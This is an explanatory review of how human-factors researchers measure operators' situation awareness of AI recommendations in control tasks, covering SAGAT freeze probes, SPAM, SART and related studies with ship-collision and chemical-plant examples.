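# Measuring whether human operators understand AI recommendations in control tasks

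## What operators need to know, and the kinds of measure

In many jobs where mistakes are dangerous, a computer recommends an action and a person decides whether to allow it. Engineers call this a human-in-the-loop control task. For example, collision-avoidance software proposes a new course to a ship's officer, and a similar program proposes a new heading, called an advisory, to an air traffic controller. The operator is there to stop wrong recommendations, which requires some knowledge of what is going on outside and what the machine is doing. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have developed tests of that knowledge. Some tests question the operator in the middle of the task, while others use questionnaires, interviews, timing or eye tracking.

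Suppose that a cargo ship is under way at night with one officer on the bridge. A ferry is crossing from the right, so the collision regulations oblige the cargo ship to keep clear. A small fishing boat lies off the starboard (right-hand) bow. The collision-avoidance system proposes a turn of 20 degrees to starboard, to pass behind the ferry, and the officer has half a minute to accept. The officer may or may not know:

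- where the other vessels are and how they are moving;
- what the system proposes;
- why it proposes that, and not, say, slowing down;
- what it will do next, once the ship has turned;
- when it is likely to be wrong.

One such system is Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), which suggests a change of course or speed and can play the manoeuvre forward on the electronic chart. Its calculations treat every other ship as keeping its present course and speed. In *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) had 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, use AIM on simulated bridges. The settings in these trials brought up suggestions when the closest approach was still 20 to 24 minutes away, so half a minute is a hard case.

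### The traffic and the system

The first item on the list concerns the sea and the other four concern the machine, and an officer can understand one well and the other poorly. Suppose the fishing boat has no AIS transmitter (AIS is the radio broadcast in which ships report their position, course and speed), and the system uses only AIS. One officer has found the boat on the radar and judged its drift, but accepts the turn because he assumes the system has also detected the boat and allowed for it. A second officer knows that the system has only AIS, but has been doing paperwork and has not looked at the radar for ten minutes, and he accepts the turn too. Questions about the traffic would not reveal the first officer's mistake, and questions about the system would not reveal the second's. A system without radar data is realistic, since Aylward and colleagues could not connect radar data to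 AIM for technical reasons and ran their trials without it.

Their interviews describe a position close to the first officer's. The navigators were dealing with only three ships at a time, in clear weather, and AIM's suggestion agreed with their own plan most of the time. They liked it when it did, and one spoke of having a "co-pilot". But they also described AIM as a "black box" and wanted to know how and why the suggestions arose. A navigator can reasonably accept a turn because it matches their own plan, without understanding the system, so comfort with the suggestions is poor evidence of understanding them. Aylward and colleagues collected opinions and did not score anyone's knowledge, so we don't know how much any of the 19 understood.

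*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, gives a longer list of what people need to know about an AI system. The list includes the system's status, goals and assignments, the validity of its underlying data, how confident it is, whether it is able to do the task, and what it is about to do. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition of awareness most of this field uses, similarly distinguishes awareness of the task, of the AI agent, and of the teamwork between the person and the agent.

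Some experimenters measure operators' awareness of the system separately. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz and colleagues had 60 people watch a robot teammate while also looking out for threats in a virtual environment, and included a separate measure of their awareness of the robot. But in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 studies of transparency and found that only nine measured awareness of any sort. Transparency here means how much of a system's inputs, reasoning, plans and uncertainty the display shows.

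### Three levels, applied twice

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness (SA) has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the elements in one's surroundings, level 2 is comprehension of what they mean, and level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future. The officer who has seen the ferry's lights has level 1. Recognising that the ferry has right of way is level 2, and working out that it will pass 300 metres ahead if nobody turns is level 3.

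The levels are popular partly because they are easy to turn into questions, but not everyone accepts that they describe anything in the mind. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections. Sarter and Woods suggested in 1995 that situation awareness is "just a label" for a variety of mental activities. Smith and Hancock described a loop in which expectations steer what a person looks for and what the person finds revises those expectations, so a snapshot at one moment misses the process. Others place awareness in the whole working system, so that on a ship's bridge it is spread across the officer, the lookout and the radar screen. Dekker warned that it is easy to blame someone after an accident for having "lost situation awareness". These disputes affect measurement, because a researcher who scores an officer's answers is already treating awareness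 as knowledge in one person's head. That view works reasonably well for the narrower question of whether one officer understands one proposed turn.

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies the same levels to explainable AI, the research that tries to make a system's behaviour understandable to its users. A level 1 explanation covers what the system did or decided, level 2 covers why it did so, and level 3 covers what it will do next or would do if circumstances changed. An explanation is good to the extent that it gives the user the knowledge the job requires. The two sets of levels give six kinds of question for the officer.

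| Level | About the traffic | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Where is the fishing boat? | What turn does the system propose? |
| 2. Comprehension | Which vessel must give way? | Why a turn, and not a reduction in speed? |
| 3. Projection | How close will the ferry pass if nobody turns? | What would the system propose if the ferry slowed down? |

The second system question takes the form "why this and not that" because people who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind, and an answer that ignores it misses what they wanted to know. Levels 2 and 3 also differ more than they seem to. An officer may learn that the system turned the ship because the ferry would otherwise have come within half a nautical mile. That explains one decision, but not what the system would have done if the ferry had been a little farther off or had a second ship behind it. Sanneman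 and Shah distinguish two skills at Level 3. In forward simulation, the user predicts the output for a changed input. In backward reasoning, the user starts from an outcome, such as the system leaving the course alone, and works out which inputs would produce it. "When is it likely to be wrong?" is also a Level 3 question, because answering it means predicting how the system will perform in conditions that have not yet arisen.

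The method for testing all this comes from the study of pilots. An analyst first breaks the job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires at each level. The experimenter then stops a simulated mission at random moments and asks the operator for that information. In the paper's example, an engineer monitors the health of a rover searching for water on another planet. The experimenter might ask how full the battery is, how much power the drive to the next stop will take, and whether the charge will cover both the drive and the scientific work there.

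These questions progress through the three levels, but they are all about the rover's battery, and none asks why the software chose that stop. An engineer could answer all three correctly without knowing how the rover picks its route. A test of understanding easily becomes a test of knowledge about the situation, because facts about the situation are easier to score.

Display designers must also choose what to put first. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) puts the decision first for supervisors of automatic collision avoidance. The simplest screen shows a coming 12-degree turn to starboard, the letters GW for "give way", and the planned track in three six-minute steps. A second layer shows the analysis behind the decision, with the ship on a collision course marked in red, and a third shows the raw sensor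 inputs. A supervisor with only the first layer can tell what the system will do now and next, but has to guess most of its reasons.

### Four families of measure

Armed forces routinely require new equipment to maintain or improve its users' situation awareness, but testers have no single standard way to measure it, as Mantua (2023) points out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. The instruments they choose among have different weaknesses, and three terms help in comparing them. A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, rather than something related such as confidence or workload. It is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, whether the test is repeated or scored by a second rater. Its sensitivity is how often it detects a difference that theory predicts, for instance between experienced officers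 and beginners.

Moens and colleagues classify measures of awareness as direct or indirect, and as subjective or objective. Direct measures assess awareness itself, while indirect measures infer it from its causes or effects, such as gaze or reaction time. Subjective measures depend on the operator's or an observer's judgement, and objective measures do not.

| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
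| Direct | Self-ratings | Probes |
| Indirect | Observer ratings | Physiological measures |

In a self-rating, the officer scores their own awareness after the watch, most often on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). A probe is a question with a right answer. The experimenter can ask it while the simulation is paused and the screens are blank, as in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), or while the task runs, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). Probes are called objective, and their scoring is, but an expert still decides which questions are worth asking.

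For observer ratings, a trained expert watches the officer and scores their behaviour. These ratings are mainly used in medicine, where assessors of surgeons and anaesthetists score awareness along with other non-technical skills such as communication. Awareness is the skill they score least consistently. In one review that Moens and colleagues draw on, raters using a scale for surgeons agreed well on some categories but poorly on awareness, presumably because they could hear communication but could not observe awareness directly. An observer on the bridge could see the first officer in the fishing-boat example check the radar and press accept, but could not see the officer's mistaken belief that the system had also detected the boat.

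Physiological measures include eye movements, heart rate and brain activity recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). They can be taken continuously without interrupting the work, but they also respond to things other than awareness. Heart rate, for example, rises with workload and, in some studies, with awareness. EEG looks better, but the evidence is very limited. One review included three EEG studies, all of which found a correlation with probe scores.

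The table leaves out interviews and thinking aloud because the reviews that Moens and colleagues drew on described them too sparsely to classify. This gap matters when measuring whether the officer understands a recommendation, because the most obvious question to ask is "why did you accept that?"

### Performance as a stand-in

Results alone are a poor measure of what an officer knew. Whether a ship passes clear also depends on the system, the other ships and luck, and an officer given a recommendation can be right simply by accepting it. Suppose a system's proposals are right 95 times in 100. An officer who accepts everything unread scores 95. An officer who catches three of the five bad proposals but rejects four good ones scores 94, and so ranks lower on results alone. Experimenters can plant errors in the system's output and count how many of them people catch, but that count still does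 not show what a person who missed an error had failed to know.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) combined 678 associations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26. At that level, measured awareness explains about 7 percent of the variance in performance. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness may go with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer synthesis of 87 studies, describes the association as moderate and positive.

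Endsley's meta-analysis, which the National Academies cite, is more optimistic and lists 47 studies in which SA predicted performance. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that selecting results by their statistical significance inflates the apparent effect. The lower figure is safer for planning. Performance is therefore a weak proxy for awareness, and a gain in awareness does not guarantee better performance. Unreliable instruments may account for some of the weak correlation, since they lower the correlation a study measures.

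### How good the measures are

Moens and colleagues give the broadest account of the instruments, in a review of existing reviews. They screened 2,254 articles and kept 14 systematic reviews, which together cover at least 477 primary studies and 38 tools. For most of the tools they found little evidence of validity or reliability. The 14 reviews reported no evidence of reliability for SART, the most widely used self-rating. Where evidence did exist, it was most often agreement with another SA tool, which is weak support if neither tool has passed an independent test. The reviews did fairly well on search and reporting, averaging 5.4 out of 7 on a standard checklist, but only four reported checking the quality of the studies they summarised.

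Coverage is also uneven. Researchers had used 26 of the 38 tools on healthcare workers, nine on pilots and six on drivers. Of the 25 tools with a known setting, they had used 21 in simulators and 12 in real work. Ten of the 14 reviews covered only one field, and none of those fields was shipping or air traffic control.

Probes came out best, and SAGAT was the best of them. Moens and colleagues say it "may be recommended as best practice currently". Their caution is justified because SAGAT's validity evidence comes largely from two reviews by Endsley, who invented the method, and because the method requires freezing the task, which is impossible on a real ship. Moens and colleagues advise choosing a measure first by what the tester wants to find out, then by what the setting allows. Self-ratings remain useful for finding out how confident an operator is, and observer ratings for training.

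SAGAT is a procedure with no fixed set of questions. Each research team writes its own from its analysis of the job, and Moens and colleagues ask teams to publish their questions so that others can judge them. If all the questions come from the traffic column of the table above, a study can follow every rule of the method and still give no information about whether the officer with half a minute to decide understood the turn.

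## Stopping the simulation to ask questions: the SAGAT method

Mica Endsley devised SAGAT, the freeze-and-question method, in the 1980s at Northrop, an American aircraft maker that needed to know whether new cockpit displays left fighter pilots better informed. Endsley (1988) presented the method at an aerospace electronics conference in Dayton, Ohio, in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*. Mantua describes an early comparison of old and new cockpit electronics in which the new targeting system improved pilots' ability to find enemy aircraft.

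Endsley meant the questions to cover everything the operator has to know, including how the aircraft's systems are working. Researchers can therefore ask about an AI system's proposals as well as about traffic. Her chapter in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) gives instructions for each step of the method.

### Writing the questions

The questions come from the breakdown of goals, decisions and information described earlier, called goal-directed task analysis, which the analyst usually builds from interviews with experienced operators. In the ship scene, one of the officer's goals is to pass the ferry safely. If the analyst lists only one decision under that goal, whether to alter course, all the necessary information will concern ships, and so will the questions. The analyst also has to list "accept or reject the system's proposal"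 as a decision, because the officer needs to know what the system has taken into account to make it. Moens and colleagues report a complaint that the published instructions for the analysis are mostly conceptual and leave a good deal unclear.

The six probes below are for the version of the ship scene in which the fishing boat has no AIS transmitter and the system receives only AIS data.

| Level | About | Probe | Source of the correct answer |
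|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic | Mark every vessel within three miles on this blank chart. | Simulator's record, to within a quarter of a mile |
| 1 | System | What does the system propose? (turn to starboard / turn to port / slow down / hold course and speed) | System's log |
| 2 | Traffic | Who must keep clear? (you / the ferry / both / neither) | An experienced mariner applying the regulations |
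| 2 | System | Which vessels did the system allow for? (ferry only / fishing boat only / both / neither) | System's log of its inputs |
| 3 | Traffic | How close will the ferry pass if nobody alters course or speed? (under 500 m / 500–1,000 m / 1,000–2,000 m / farther) | Simulation run forward |
| 3 | System | What would the system propose if the ferry halved its speed now? (same options as at level 1) | System run again on the altered scene |

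The chart comes first so that later questions cannot reveal the fishing boat. Studies of air traffic controllers also start with a blank map of the sector. The questions about the system are easy to score because the experimenter can look up what the software received and run it again with one thing changed. A question about why the software chose a turn over a reduction in speed would be harder to score if its designers could not explain the choice themselves.

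### Freezing the task

Participants first practise on three to five freezes so that they don't lose marks by misunderstanding a question. The experimenter asks them to work as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary. Freezes then come at random times. In Endsley's early work, participants noticed when freezes coincided with particular events or times, and could prepare for them. There are no freezes in the first three to five minutes, while the operator is still building up a picture of the situation. During a freeze, every screen goes blank. If there is a crew, everyone stops at once and answers without talking to each other.

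At each freeze, the experimenter asks questions drawn at random from the full set, including some that seem trivial at that moment. A pilot may think a question is unimportant only because he has missed the aircraft that makes it important. Also, if the experimenter asked only about urgent matters, the pilot would learn from the questions where to look once the simulation restarted.

The simulation restarts after a fixed time, even if questions remain. Moens and colleagues recommend a limit of two minutes and about 10 to 15 questions, which leaves 8 to 12 seconds for each. That is enough time for an officer to say what the system proposed, but it may not be enough to work out what it would propose if the ferry halved its speed. An experimenter who wants level 3 answers about a recommendation should probably ask fewer questions, because a low score may otherwise mean only that people ran out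 of time.

Random timing also works poorly for recommendations. If a recommendation stays on the screen for 30 seconds in every ten minutes, only about one random freeze in 20 will occur while it is there. Endsley found 30 to 60 answers per question adequate for each display under test, and getting even 30 during recommendations would take about 600 freezes. In practice, the experimenter has to schedule some freezes during recommendations, with enough freezes at other times and enough recommendations without a freeze that operators don't learn to expect a freeze when a recommendation appears.

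A real flight cannot be frozen, so Endsley cautiously suggested that one pilot might answer questions while another flies. Nuclear power researchers filmed a control room in operation and played the tapes, with freezes for questions, to people who had not been there. This avoids interrupting the plant, but Endsley pointed out that watching a situation may produce different awareness from working in it.

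### Scoring the answers

An answer is right if it is within a set tolerance of the true value in the simulator's record. In Endsley's example, a pilot's estimate of ground speed can be off by up to 10 miles an hour. A blank answer is scored the same as a wrong one, so guessing can only raise a participant's score. Endsley wants participants to guess, because experienced operators also fill gaps with reasonable assumptions when they make real decisions.

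Guessing does inflate scores on multiple-choice questions, and more so when there are fewer options. Suppose that an officer knows the answer with probability s and otherwise picks at random from k options. The expected proportion correct is then

p = s + (1 − s)/k,

and solving for s gives the usual correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

With four options, a score of 25 percent corrects to zero and a score of 70 percent to 60.

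In this invented experiment, twenty officers work through simulated crossings, some with a panel beside the proposal that reads "Turn 20° to starboard to avoid collision" and some without it. Every officer does both kinds, with three freezes in each condition, which gives 60 answers per question per condition. The questions are the three about the system from the table above. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, with the corrected value in brackets.

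| Question about the system | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: what it proposes | 55 (40) | 80 (73) |
| Level 2: which vessels it allowed for | 70 (60) | 45 (27) |
| Level 3: what it would propose if the ferry slowed | 40 (20) | 40 (20) |
| All three pooled | 55 (40) | 55 (40) |

With the panel, the officers remembered the turn much better (level 1) but were much worse at saying which ships the system had taken into account (level 2). These effects cancel out in the pooled score, so a researcher who reported only that score would conclude that the panel made no difference. The words "to avoid collision" may have led the officers to assume that the system had allowed for everything nearby. The danger from the loss at level 2 outweighs the benefit of the gain at level 1, because the fishing boat lies on the side to which the ship is about to turn.

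Sixty answers are enough to detect a change of 25 points, but not one of 10. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two percentages near 50 would be about 9 points. With 30 answers, the bottom of Endsley's range, a difference would have to be about 25 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

The correction for guessing never changes which display did better on a given question, since it only rescales the score. It also does not work for people with a false belief, because they are not guessing. An officer who is sure that the system has detected the fishing boat answers "both" every time and scores 0 percent, which the formula turns into minus 33 percent. Scores well below chance suggest that many people share the same mistake, so researchers should publish the wrong answers people chose as well as the percentage correct.

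*Measures of Situation Awareness* (Fracker, 1991), a review for the US Air Force, recommends pooling scores into a composite over using profiles that show where a person is strong or weak. When two scores correlate, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share and leaves mostly error. If each score has reliability r and the two correlate at c, the reliability of their difference is (r − c)/(1 − c), and that of their sum is (r + c)/(1 + c). With r = 0.6 and c = 0.4, these are 0.33 and 0.71. This matters for anyone who wants to tell an individual officer that their comprehension lags behind their perception. But an experimenter comparing two displays averages over all the officers, and can make up for noisy answers by collecting more of them.

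### Automation and the loss of comprehension

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used scored questions to study people who supervise an automated system. These people often do badly when they must take over from failed automation. Possible reasons include lost skills, complacency, changes in the feedback they receive, and a shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching it.

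Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that draws on stored expert knowledge. The five conditions ran from no automation to full automation. The participant decided unaided, the program gave advice, the program made a choice for the participant to approve, the program went ahead unless the participant vetoed its choice, or the program decided alone. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to manage without it.

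Level 2 awareness was lower under full automation than under partial automation or none, while level 1 hardly changed. Lower awareness was accompanied by slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, and the scores fit that explanation. People under full automation had taken in the data but had not needed to work out what it meant. Averaging the two levels would have made the effect look smaller.

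Partial control reduced the loss, which encouraged research on arrangements between manual work and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compares a range of them in a dynamic control task. These results suggest that approving proposals is less damaging for the officer on the bridge than watching a system that acts alone. But the comprehension that fell in the 1995 experiment was of the navigation problem, not of the expert system's reasons.

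### Does it measure memory?

Every SAGAT question partly tests memory because the screens are blank. An officer who can read the proposed heading at a glance has little reason to memorise it, and if he can't recall it, he gets the same score as an officer who never knew it. The method described in the next section leaves the screens on for this reason.

Endsley bases her reply partly on an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots answered questions after delays of different lengths. She found virtually no increase in error, even after six minutes. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which people use to hold a telephone number in mind while dialling.

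Fracker thought the six-minute result was a problem for the method. In laboratory studies, unrehearsed material fades from working memory within seconds, so pilots who do equally well after six minutes must be using something else. Endsley proposed that experts keep a meaningful picture of the battle in long-term memory. Fracker raised another possibility, that the pilots had not been aware of the information until the question prompted them to infer it from experience. He distinguished momentary awareness, which a person has while acting, from reflective awareness, which a person can put together when asked. An officer might never think about radar data while deciding on the turn, but work out when asked that the system could not have known about the fishing boat, and SAGAT would score his answer as correct. The risk of mistaking inference for awareness is greater with questions about a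 system's reasoning than with questions about positions, which are hard to deduce.

Remembering more is also not always better. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a summary of the method on an aviation safety website, cites an experiment in which controllers recalled twice as much about "hot" aircraft, those needing a lot of control, as about "cold" ones. Good controllers may forget the cold aircraft because they don't need to remember them, yet weighting all aircraft equally lowers their scores for doing so. The summary suggests asking experts how much each item matters and weighting the scores accordingly. An officer should lose fewer marks for forgetting a ship that passed ten minutes ago than for forgetting the ferry.

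### Do freezes and questions change what people do?

In 1995 Endsley tested whether the possibility of a freeze affects pilots' performance. Six former military fighter pilots, with an average of 2,800 flying hours, flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. She told them before a third of the missions that there would be no freeze, and before the rest that there might be one. Half of the missions in the second group were frozen. Kills were almost identical in the three conditions (p = 0.86). The pilots lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they had been warned of a possible freeze but none occurred, though the differences in losses were not significant (p = 0.22).

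Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. The analysis also pooled all 90 missions, so differences between pilots added to the noise and made an effect harder to detect. Better evidence came later in Endsley's 2021 review, where none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any. However, Moens and colleagues report that participants in some studies have complained about the interruptions.

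The critics also worried that freezes could change awareness itself, even if kills and losses stayed the same. Sarter and Woods wrote in 1995 that stopping a simulation to prompt the pilot was "likely to disturb the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". A question can remind people of something they would not otherwise have thought of. It can also steer their attention afterwards, since a pilot who has been asked for his fuel level will probably watch the fuel gauge. Fracker's solution was to end the mission after the first freeze and never use the same person again, which he admitted was impractical when pilots were scarce.

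Endsley's remedy is to ask about so many things that nobody can prepare for all of them. This works reasonably well for traffic, because an officer watches the other ships anyway and a question about one of them adds little. But a question about the system, such as "Which vessels did the system allow for?", may give an officer the idea, for the first time, that it could have missed one, and he will probably check the next proposal. An experimenter can look for this effect by comparing answers at the first freeze with answers at later ones, or by asking half of the participants the system questions only at the last freeze. If scores on the system questions rise from freeze to freeze and scores on the traffic questions do not, participants are probably learning about the system from the test.

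### Is there anything to measure?

If situation awareness is only a label, as Sarter and Woods suggested, a SAGAT score may not measure anything. Charles Billings, who wrote the opening commentary in Garland and Endsley, argued that an abstraction cannot be measured. He also warned against using situation awareness to explain errors, because the reasoning is circular. An investigator says that a crew made a mistake because they had lost situation awareness, then cites the mistake as evidence that they had lost it.

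Gary Reid, an Air Force researcher, answered in the same volume with a comparison to mental workload. People had raised similar objections to mental workload around 1980, but it had since become a normal part of evaluating new equipment. He thought such constructs should be judged by how useful they are, not by whether they are correct. In his view, a measure gains support when it shows differences where theory predicts them and only there.

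SAGAT avoids the circularity Billings objected to, because the experimenter marks the answers against a record and does not need to know how the encounter ended. A researcher could even drop the term "situation awareness" and report only that 45 percent of answers about which vessels the system had allowed for were correct. The objection applies more strongly to a single overall score presented as the amount of awareness a person has.

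Dekker's worry that people use lost awareness to assign blame also applies to SAGAT. Richard Pew distinguished between ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could reach with the information provided, and actual awareness, which is what the operator has. If nothing on the bridge shows that the system lacks radar data, even the most careful officer may be unable to answer the level 2 system question correctly. Billings concluded that operators who fall short of attainable awareness need better training or better-presented information, while attainable awareness that falls short of the ideal is a design problem. Researchers who use SAGAT on recommendations should therefore check that an attentive person could have found the answer to every question.

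### How often it detects a difference

Endsley's 2021 review covers 243 studies of SAGAT, its main rival SPAM, and their variants. SAGAT's sensitivity, the share of studies that found the expected difference, was 85.5 percent across 152 studies. It was 94 percent among the 64 studies that used the method as Endsley intended, with real freezes, separate analysis by level or by question, and enough data. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 80 percent in the other 88 studies, some of which asked questions only at the end of a trial, added all the answers together, or used only one or two freezes.

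Following the procedure does not explain the whole gap between 94 and 80 percent. One condition for being counted among the 64 was a sufficient sample size, and larger studies detect more differences with any method. Studies with disappointing results are also less likely to be published, and Moens and colleagues suspect that published studies have better questions than unpublished ones. Sensitivity also does not cover the second half of Reid's test, since a measure that showed a difference in every comparison would score 100 percent. Still, the method has worked across many fields and research teams, which is good evidence that well-written probes detect real changes in what people know.

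There is much less evidence that the scores are repeatable. In *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues examined SAGAT's reliability across five studies and found evidence in only two. That evidence was positive but of low quality. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions go together, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Values above 0.7 are usually considered acceptable. A low alpha is not necessarily a fault in SAGAT, because an officer may know where the ferry is without knowing which sensors the system uses.

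Testing the same people twice is a more direct check of reliability. Endsley reported high reliability for four people across two sets of trials. Fracker tested people who were not pilots on two consecutive days, freezing a simulated air battle and removing one aircraft from the screen. Between the two days, scores for recalling the aircraft's position correlated at only 0.13, and scores for recalling whether it was friend, foe or neutral correlated at 0.49. He thought that people had improved with practice at different rates, and that he might have measured position more precisely than people remember it. The average effects of his experimental conditions were much more consistent from one experiment to the next. This evidence suggests that SAGAT is better suited to comparing two displays than to judging which of two officers is fit for watch duty.

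## Questions during the task and self-ratings: a control room with an AI adviser

SAGAT works only where the experimenter can stop the task and blank the screens. Otherwise, a tester can ask questions while the operator works, as in SPAM, or ask afterwards how aware the operator felt, as in SART. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used both methods with people running a simulated chemical plant, about half of whom had an AI adviser. The group with the adviser worked faster but scored lower on both measures of awareness. The meaning of those scores depends on how each measure works and how the experimenters used it.

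### The plant and the adviser

The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Participants ran it from three screens, which showed an overview, diagrams of each section, and a support panel with alarms and written procedures. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full dataset of 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups with increasing amounts of support. Abbas and colleagues compare the two groups with the most support. Both had on-screen procedures for every alarm, and one also had the adviser. The preprint gives a total of 47 participants but group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

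Each participant worked through three faults, in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand, because the tank can implode if the pressure drops too far.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup, which starts slowly, and meanwhile turns down the pump that empties the tank.
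- A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section. Adjusting the cooling water doesn't help, so a supervisor sends someone to the site, and the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms come in.

The adviser combines two programs. One is an influence diagram, a probabilistic model built on expert knowledge, which identifies the fault and selects the relevant step of the procedure. The other, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to keep the process close to its target values, proposes an exact controller setting. The panel shows the exact setting only if it falls within the influence diagram's range of reasonable settings. Otherwise it shows the range.

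In the first scenario, the panel might show the operator the cause of the fault, the step to take and a number to enter for the nitrogen flow, sometimes before any alarm sounds. The operator presses a button to acknowledge the advice and then makes the change by hand. The button blinks whenever the advice changes. Abbas and colleagues do not describe any explanation for the recommended number.

### What the experimenters measured

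| Source | Measures |
|---|---|
| Questions during the scenario | SPAM |
| Questionnaires after each scenario | SART; workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six rating scales; usefulness of the alarms and procedures |
| Questionnaire at the end | How explainable, trustworthy and helpful the adviser was; how much work it added; how important it was to check it |
| Simulator logs | Alarms; procedures and diagrams opened; acknowledgements of the adviser; distance between the operator's setting and the adviser's |
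| Performance, from the logs | Times to the first action, the last action and recovery; accuracy; damage to the plant |
| Eye tracker | Length of fixations (pauses of the gaze), speed and size of eye movements, pupil size, maps of where people looked |
| Smartwatch | Pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature |

The list contains no scored question about why the adviser proposed what it did. The distance between the operator's setting and the adviser's comes closest, but it measures compliance, so an operator who copies the number without thinking gets a perfect score. The distance also depends on speed. In the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the adviser constantly and abruptly changes the setting when handling the overheating reactor, so an operator who fully understood the advice could still fall behind.

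Accuracy is measured separately, against the fixed value in the operating manual. Because the adviser's number changes with the state of the plant, an operator who follows the adviser exactly can lose marks for accuracy.

### Faster, but with lower awareness scores

The group with the adviser acted sooner, recovered the plant sooner, had fewer alarms and opened fewer diagrams. Their settings were closer to the manual's, and they rated their workload lower. The two groups differed little in whether they recovered the plant and in how serious the consequences were. Gaze maps show that the group with the adviser looked at the advice more than at the procedures.

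Operators with the AI adviser had lower SART and SPAM scores. Abbas and colleagues report this in the results and discussion of their preprint, but its abstract and conclusion say that awareness rose. The journal version's abstract also reports an increase, while its introduction warns of reduced awareness and over-reliance. The preprint also contradicts itself on overall performance, which is better without the adviser in the results section and better with it in the discussion. The detailed comparison is the better guide on both points because it gives the scores themselves. But these are group averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with no significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

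Many of the other findings are correlations across participants. People whose settings were closer to the adviser's recovered the plant faster and had higher SPAM scores. SPAM scores were also higher among people who acknowledged the advice more often and those who found the adviser more explainable. Abbas and colleagues write that a better understanding of the adviser "yields" higher awareness, but the experiment did not vary how well people understood it. Perhaps the more able students understood both the plant and the adviser better, or perhaps people who were already aware of the plant's state had more time to read the advice.

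Some of the correlations are probably due to chance. Abbas and colleagues picked out those above 0.4. About 24 people used the adviser, and in a group that size two unrelated measures will have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about one time in 20. More than 30 measures make over 400 pairs, so about 20 such correlations would appear by chance.

The preprint also compares two participants. The one who used both the written advice and the exact settings had higher awareness and a higher workload than the one who used only the written advice, but the consequences for the plant were worse. A comparison of two people is only an illustration.

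The logs may be more useful for predicting failure than for explaining it. A statistical model trained on them predicted with 95.8 percent accuracy which participants would fail the third scenario. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which uses data from the same kind of plant simulator with four support set-ups, also found logged behaviour that helps predict correct responses to alarms. A supervisor could act on a prediction of failure, but it would not show whether the operator had misread the plant, misunderstood the adviser, or understood both and run out of time.

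### How SPAM works

Francis Durso and colleagues introduced SPAM in 1995, in a pilot study on chess expertise. In its usual form, which Green, Armstrong and Mantua outline in their 2023 article on operational testing, a question goes as follows:

1. The operator works as normal with every display on, and a signal indicates that a question is waiting.
2. The operator accepts the question when the work allows. The experimenter records the time from signal to acceptance.
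3. The experimenter asks the question, for instance "Is the pressure in the methanol tank rising or falling?" The operator may look at the screens.
4. The operator answers. The experimenter records the answer and the time from question to answer.

Researchers usually treat the first time as a sign of workload, because busy people take longer to accept a question, and the second, for correct answers, as a sign of awareness. Someone who already knows the answer gives it at once, someone who knows where to look takes a little longer, and someone who has lost track has to search. Unlike SAGAT, SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find a value. This suits a control room, where operators don't memorise every reading.

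Workload also affects the second time, between accepting the question and answering it. Suppose the question is which nitrogen supply is feeding the tank. One operator knows that it is the backup, but an alarm sounds just after she accepts the question, so she deals with the alarm first and answers after nine seconds. Another operator does not know but has nothing else to do, so he reads the answer off the tank diagram in four seconds. His shorter answer time would make him appear better informed than her.

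An experimenter can partly correct for this by mixing in questions that everyone can answer, such as the participant's own name, and comparing the times. If those answers are slow too, the operator is busy. Logging the alarms that sound between question and answer also helps. The experimenter also needs to report the proportion of correct answers, because timing only the correct ones leaves out whatever the operator did not know.

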